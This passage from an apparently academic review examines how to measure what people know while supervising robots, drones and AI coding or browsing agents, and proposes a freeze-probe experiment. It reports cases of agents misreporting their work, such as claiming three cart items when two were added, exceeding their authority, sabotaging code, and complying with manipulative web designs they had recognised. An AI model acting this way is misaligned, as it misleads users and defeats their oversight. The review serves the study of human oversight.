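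Another weakness is that the difficulty of the queries changed with the size of the fleet. One mission question was which of the five buildings had drones working on them. With 15 drones, the answer was probably "all of them" more often, which may be why scores went up. Counting stoppages, however, was probably harder with a larger fleet because there were more of them.

SART has a more basic problem here. It subtracts demand from the score, so a larger fleet should lower the score even if pilots know just as much about the drones. The pilots' workload ratings did rise with fleet size, so their SART scores are reasonable evidence that they felt busier, but not that they knew less.

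Wattearachchi and colleagues also used both SAGAT and SART with their swarm of 20 robots. In their second attempts, people with higher SAGAT scores got the robots closer to the target, with a correlation of about .6. The correlation was stronger for perception and projection than for comprehension. SART scores did not significantly predict how close the robots got. They focused on second attempts partly because more correlations were significant there, so the true relationship with SAGAT scores is probably weaker.

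The study reports a correlation of −.51 between SAGAT and SART, which would mean that people who knew more rated themselves as less aware, but describes it as showing that they rated themselves as more aware. Until someone resolves this contradiction, the study can't count as evidence that SART agrees with SAGAT.

The evidence is weakest when SART is the only measure. In *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey (2022) had 180 people defend cities from missiles in an online game, with help from an aiming agent that made the wrong decision 20% of the time. Each of six groups saw a different visual explanation, with two explanations for each level of the transparency model. The researchers tested the levels separately, unlike the experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed.

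The explanations affected performance. Without the aiming agent, people who saw numbers showing which missiles to target first hit slightly more of the threatening missiles than they had with no help. People who saw lines tracing the agent's plan hit fewer. The three-item SART showed no significant differences between the groups, and we can't tell from its scores why performance changed. The lines may have misled people about the agent or cluttered the screen.

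No SART item mentions the agent. Someone who rates their understanding of the situation may be thinking of the missiles, the agent or the rules of the game, so the null result doesn't show that the explanations failed to teach people about the agent. The experimenters would have learned more by freezing the game a few times and asking which missile the agent would aim at next and whether that missile was really heading for a city. The correct answers to both questions were already available in the game.

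## Measuring what users know about an AI agent's work

An AI agent built on a language model can carry out a long task with tools such as a browser or code editor. A user might ask an agent to add discount codes to an online shop. The agent reads files, edits them, runs tests and reports back, while the user watches, does something else, or starts another agent.

For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents at once, most often three. The developers sometimes missed that an agent had stalled or needed an answer, and lost track of which agent was working on what. They could hardly read everything their agents wrote. Long and colleagues cite a figure from the AI company Anthropic that one request leads to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, which would take an average reader about 13 minutes.

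Many users don't try to follow an agent's work. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) logged what people did while an agent worked, typically for a little over a minute at a time. With the ordinary interface, people left the agent's browser tab in 26 of 56 waits to check messages, shop or do other work.

Users may also miss the most serious failures. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) identified 23 kinds of failure, such as an agent exceeding its authority or misreporting what it had done, from 163,487 Reddit posts. When they asked 73 experienced users about these failures, the ones users rated as most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. These ratings are opinions, though, and users can't count the failures they missed.

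SAGAT and SPAM would suit this problem, but no published study appears to have used either with people supervising a language-model agent. The 2026 SAGAT studies by Qu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues were about a robot and drones. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), research on how users oversee AI systems in real settings is only beginning. So far, researchers have had users rate their own understanding, tested their knowledge afterwards, planted faults for them to find, or had them check finished work.

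### Ratings of understanding

Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat that lists choices the agent has made without being asked and suggests ideas to explore. Sixteen people each did two tasks, one with the panel and one without. Half made short videos and the other half built small web applications. After both tasks, they rated each experience from 1 to 7.

| Median rating | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar | p |
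|---|---|---|---|
| Understood what the AI was doing while they waited | 4.5 | 5.0 | .268 |
| Noticed choices they had not asked for | 5.0 | 6.0 | .242 |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 | .005 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 | .003 |

People felt more involved and worked harder, but did not clearly feel that they understood more. With 16 people, the study had slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting a moderate improvement, so there may have been one. Six participants discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working, which suggests that at least some of them learned something from the panel. Learning more could also have lowered their ratings, because someone who discovers three choices they hadn't known about may wonder what else they have missed. We can't know whether their understanding improved without asking them questions and marking the answers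 against what the agent did.

Long and colleagues also relied on ratings. Their tool, ParallelPilot, helps developers plan work for several agents and shows on a dashboard which ones need attention. Sixteen developers did one set of six small programming jobs with the tool and another set without it. With it, they finished 63% more jobs per minute, ran about one more agent at their busiest moment and reported better awareness of the agents. However, they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents.

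This combination makes sense if the dashboard showed participants which agent was waiting but not whether its code was right. Long and colleagues similarly distinguish awareness of progress from knowledge of the details a developer needs to steer the work. Participants didn't have to review code, so the experiment can't show whether they knew those details. Some of the ratings were also unnecessary, because the experimenters could have paused the work, asked participants whether an agent was waiting for them, and checked their answers against the record.

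### Tests after the work is done

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested what 54 computer science students knew about code they had just produced. The students, who did not know they would be tested, built a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write the code or adapt the examples themselves.

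The test had 12 questions about each student's own code, which the student could no longer see except for snippets in the questions. Students with the agent had produced more accurate games in less time, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the test (p < .002).

Half of the questions were about which elements, functions or snippets the code contained. The memory objection to SAGAT applies to these, since a programmer can search a file in seconds. But the agent group also did worse when asked what a particular snippet was for, and hiding the rest of the code explains that result less convincingly. The group showed no reliable disadvantage on questions about how the game would behave if a snippet changed, and those questions may be closest to what a programmer needs to know before editing.

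The students then had to extend their games without the agent. Those who had used it did slightly better, but they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, the agent group did worse. A language model wrote the questions from each student's code, so students whose agents had written complicated code may have got harder questions. Part of the gap could therefore come from the code itself, though complicated code would still be a problem for anyone who has to maintain it.

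Working code is poor evidence that the developer who submitted it understands it. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) had ten experienced developers use a coding agent on an unfamiliar application with about 67,000 lines of code. Afterwards the developers explained their process and how their solution worked. Three language models graded the two explanations separately, comparing the second with the submitted code. One developer passed 112 of 136 automated tests but scored 0 out of 14 for understanding, having hardly looked at any files. Another passed only 31 tests but scored 10 for understanding. The comparison is rough because the understanding scores covered only the first two tasks, but judging understanding by passed tests alone would have ranked these two developers in the wrong order.

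Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, graded users' descriptions in more detail. Aporia is a coding assistant that asks yes-or-no questions about the design, such as whether authors should be able to see who reviewed their paper, and keeps a list of the answers. Fourteen programmers added features to a conference website, once with Aporia and once with an ordinary coding agent, Claude Code. They then described the rules they had implemented, without access to the code or the running site. The researchers split each description into single rules and compared these with the code. For example, one participant wrote that users unrelated to a paper could see nothing, but the code let them open the paper.

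On average, 4.7% of the rules that people described contradicted the code when they used Aporia, compared with 12.1% when they used Claude Code. People described about 11 rules each, so they made roughly one error for every two people with Aporia and slightly more than one error per person with Claude Code. The researchers' statistical model estimates a 79% reduction, more than the 61% implied by the two averages. The model, as described, has no term for individual participants. Errors by the same person are probably correlated, so the reported p-value (below .001) is probably too low.

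The test may also have favoured Aporia, because Aporia had asked people about the same kind of rules that they later had to describe. This is a legitimate benefit if those rules are what a programmer needs to know, but the test result doesn't show that people better understood parts of the code that Aporia never asked about.

Participants rated their confidence before and after describing the rules. The two ratings correlated at .70 when people used Aporia and .26 when they used Claude Code. The researchers took the higher correlation as a sign that people had already thought their designs through with Aporia. However, someone can be equally confident both times and still be wrong. With only 14 people, the difference between the correlations could easily be due to chance.

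### Faults planted in the agent's work

An experimenter can also plant a fault and see whether the user catches it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

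Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent faults, or 39%. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only about 0.2 to 0.3 points higher when they had fixed the fault than when they missed it.

Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the code were more informative, averaging 4.14 for the faults they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. People may be better at judging what they did than what they know. Even so, the ratings were useful mainly for comparing tasks done by the same person, since someone who generally gave high ratings did not necessarily check more than someone who gave low ones.

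Eye tracking was less helpful because its results were inconsistent. Across all participants, people looked at fewer separate points per minute in the tasks where they fixed the fault, but the 16 who fixed one silent fault and missed the other looked at more points per minute in the task where they fixed it. Time was a better guide. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although the longer time includes the repair.

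Finding a planted fault requires useful knowledge, but a missed fault doesn't show which knowledge was missing. The user may not have looked at the code, or may have misread it or forgotten the requirement. Dissanayake and colleagues found that some participants ran only general checks, while others produced evidence of the fault and misinterpreted it. The first group might need help deciding what to test, and the second might need clearer results. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of fault. Participants fixed 75% of the faults in one task and 8% in another.

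People can also miss deliberate sabotage. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even with explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code. Those who accepted it may have noticed the warning, since some said they had not dwelt on it.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested 16 kinds of manipulative web design, such as preselected settings that assume the user consents. Human supervision helped to avoid more of them, but it narrowed the supervisor's attention and added to their mental load. Avoiding a manipulation is also different from noticing it. Some agents recognized a manipulation in their written reasoning but went along with it to finish the task, and a hurried person might do the same.

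### Checking finished work

Many users look at an agent's work only when it is finished. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people check the work of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 participants. In the third study, participants had to find errors in the agent's answers to questions. A new display showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed.

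| Effect of the new display | Size in standard deviations (Hedges' g) |
|---|---|
| Time to find errors | −0.65 |
| Accuracy | 0.18 |
| Confidence in the agent when the person missed an error | 0.85 |

With the display, people found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The study was too small to rule out a moderate gain in accuracy. A researcher who had measured only speed and confidence would have concluded that the display was a clear success.

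In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process, which suggests one reason why they trusted it. Participants also caught fewer errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps than with either of the other two experimental displays. Those who accepted wrong answers may have had good agent awareness and still not known, for example, that a museum was closed on the day the agent had chosen. Questions about the agent's steps therefore can't replace questions about the result.

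### An illustrative freeze probe for a coding agent

A freeze probe could test several kinds of knowledge while the agent is still working. The design below is an untested illustration.

Each participant asks a coding agent to add discount codes to an online shop, including codes that expire. The agent works for about 20 minutes on a sealed copy of the shop. At random times after the first three minutes, the experimenter's software lets the current command finish, blocks the next one, saves a copy of everything and blanks the screen. If the agent kept working behind the blank screen, the participant's answers would go out of date as they gave them. Qu and colleagues also paused their robot when they hid the display.

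Participants then have two minutes to answer a random selection of queries such as these, each scored separately.

| Query | Level | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these 12 files has the agent changed? | 1 | The saved files, compared with the originals |
| Which tests has it skipped, if any? | 1 | The log of commands |
| Would the shop now reject an expired code? | 2 | A hidden test run on the saved copy |
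| Why did it skip the payment test? | 2 | The log for the reason it gave, and repeated runs for whether that reason mattered |
| What will it do next? | 3 | Repeated runs from the saved copy |
| Is it waiting for you to decide anything? | Teamwork | The log of requests to the user |

The file query needs a score that penalizes wrong guesses. For questions of this type, Xu and colleagues used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items that appear in both the answer and the ground truth by the number that appear in either. If the agent has changed four files and a participant names two of them and one it has not changed, two files appear in both and five appear in either, so the score is 2/5, or 0.4. Someone who ticks all 12 files names every changed file but scores 4/12, or about 0.33.

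### What the log can and can't settle

The command log and saved files are good evidence of what the agent did, but the agent's own account is less reliable. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' sessions, the agent reported adding three items to a shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. An experimenter who checked answers against the agent's account would have marked this participant correct.

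Logs also leave out what the user wants. Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, studied how one worker hands an unfinished task to another. They point out that system records are precise but omit intentions, while people report their intentions and plans but omit or misremember other details. In the shop example, the log can show that the agent let customers combine two codes, but not whether the user would object. The experimenter could write down the requirements before the run, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people often changed what they considered a correct result during the work. It would be safer to ask participants at the freeze what they now want, and to score their answers about the code separately.

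As with the search robot, the agent's reasons are harder to establish than its actions. Suppose the agent writes that it skipped the payment test because there was no network connection. That may be true, or the agent may have skipped the test because the test kept failing. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite work showing that a language model's explanations may not match the process that produced its output.

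The experimenter can check the agent's stated reason for skipping the test by restarting the agent from a copy saved just before the skip, many times with the network off and many times with it on.

| Times the agent skips the payment test | Network off | Network on | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the stated reason mattered | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 | The missing network largely explains the skipped test |
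| If it did not | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 | Something else led the agent to skip it |

Both sets of runs are necessary because an agent may act differently each time even when nothing has changed. The result supports two separate queries. The experimenter can answer "What reason did the agent give?" from the log and "Would it have run the test if the network had been on?" from the repeated runs. Neither answer gives a complete account of the agent's reasons. If the experimenter got the second result, they would know that the network was not the explanation, but would still have to guess at others and test them in the same way.

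The same variation makes it difficult to score predictions. Suppose the experimenter restarts the agent 20 times from the point of the freeze. It runs the tests next in 11 runs, edits another file in 6 and asks the user a question in 3. The best prediction is that it will run the tests, but that is right only 55% of the time. If the agent edits a file when the session resumes, a participant who knew the agent well and predicted tests gets no credit, while one who guessed an edit gets full marks.

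One remedy is to give partial credit according to how common each step was, with 1 point for running the tests, 6/11 for editing a file and 3/11 for asking a question. Another is to ask about something that happens in nearly every run, such as whether the agent will change the database before it finishes. But asking only about predictable events will make the agent look easier to follow than it is.

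Xu and colleagues marked pilots' predictions about drones by whether each prediction fitted the reason the pilot gave for it. This doesn't require knowing the future, but two pilots could make opposite predictions for sensible reasons and both get full marks. The method is better suited to testing how people reason than whether they know what will happen.

Repeated runs also require a task that can restart from the same point. An isolated copy of a shop's code allows this, but a live travel site may change its prices between runs, and an agent can't easily undo a ticket purchase. Experiments on web tasks would therefore need simulated sites.

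### Choosing what the user ought to know

Users may have good reasons not to follow every detail. One of Pu and colleagues' participants, a designer without a coding background, deliberately left the choice of algorithm to the agent but wanted to know where it had got the spacing and the font. Some people interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said they checked less when the stakes were low or the agent had been doing well. A user like this may be supervising sensibly and still score badly on the file query.

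The experimenter could ask participants beforehand what they intend to leave to the agent, and report queries about that work separately. These queries should not be dropped, because people may not realize what they are giving up. Someone who delegates "the database work" may still need to know that the agent is about to delete customers' orders. Queries about irreversible actions, spending and private data should probably count toward every participant's main score, whatever they delegated.

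For other decisions, researchers could adapt a method from *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026). Sun, Yan and colleagues built their test for software that monitors coding agents, not for people, but they also needed a list of decisions that a user ought to check. For one part, they looked for cases in which a user later objected to something the agent did, then traced the objection back to the decision and the evidence for it. After two rounds of review, human reviewers agreed on 93 of 100 cases.

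The weakness of this method is that people object only to decisions they have noticed, so a list built from objections would leave out the ones they never discovered. Those are the decisions that are most important to include in a test of awareness. Sun and colleagues partly solve this in another part of their test by planting changes in the code that existing tests don't catch. An experimenter could use both objections and planted changes.

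Users don't need to remember some details as long as they can find them when needed. To test whether they can, an experimenter could pause the task, as in SAGAT, but leave the screen visible and time the answers, as in SPAM. But the quickest way to find out which files have changed, for example, may be to ask the agent. Response time would then depend partly on how fast the agent replies, and accuracy on whether its reply is true. The experimenter would have to either block the chat during the query or allow it and record whether the participant checked the reply.

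### When the question prompts the check

The query "Why did it skip the payment test?" reveals that the agent skipped that test. A participant who had missed this would probably look into it as soon as the screen came back. Asking which tests the agent has skipped, if any, reveals less, but it still suggests looking for skipped tests.

Some evidence suggests that such questions make people reconsider an agent's work. In Kasibatla and colleagues' study, seven of the 14 participants voiced doubts about their Claude Code design when the survey asked them to describe it. One realized while answering that they had approved the agent's plan too hastily. If the survey had come halfway through the task, these people might have fixed the problem, and the experimenter would have measured better supervision than the agent's ordinary users provide.

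The effect of a prompt may not last long. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults when the task just before had a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty. But if freezes work similarly, participants might check carefully for a few minutes after each one and then relax.

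An experimenter could test whether a freeze affects later fault detection by planting a fault late in the run and comparing people who had an earlier freeze with people who did not. If 39% of people normally find the fault and a freeze raises this to 59%, the experiment would need about 97 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An easier way to keep earlier freezes from affecting the scores is to end each session at its first freeze, though each participant then provides only one set of answers.

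With several agents running, the software would have to pause all of them together, because any left running could finish work or run into problems while the participant was answering. The queries should also cover every agent, including those with nothing to report, because asking about only one would direct the participant's attention to it.
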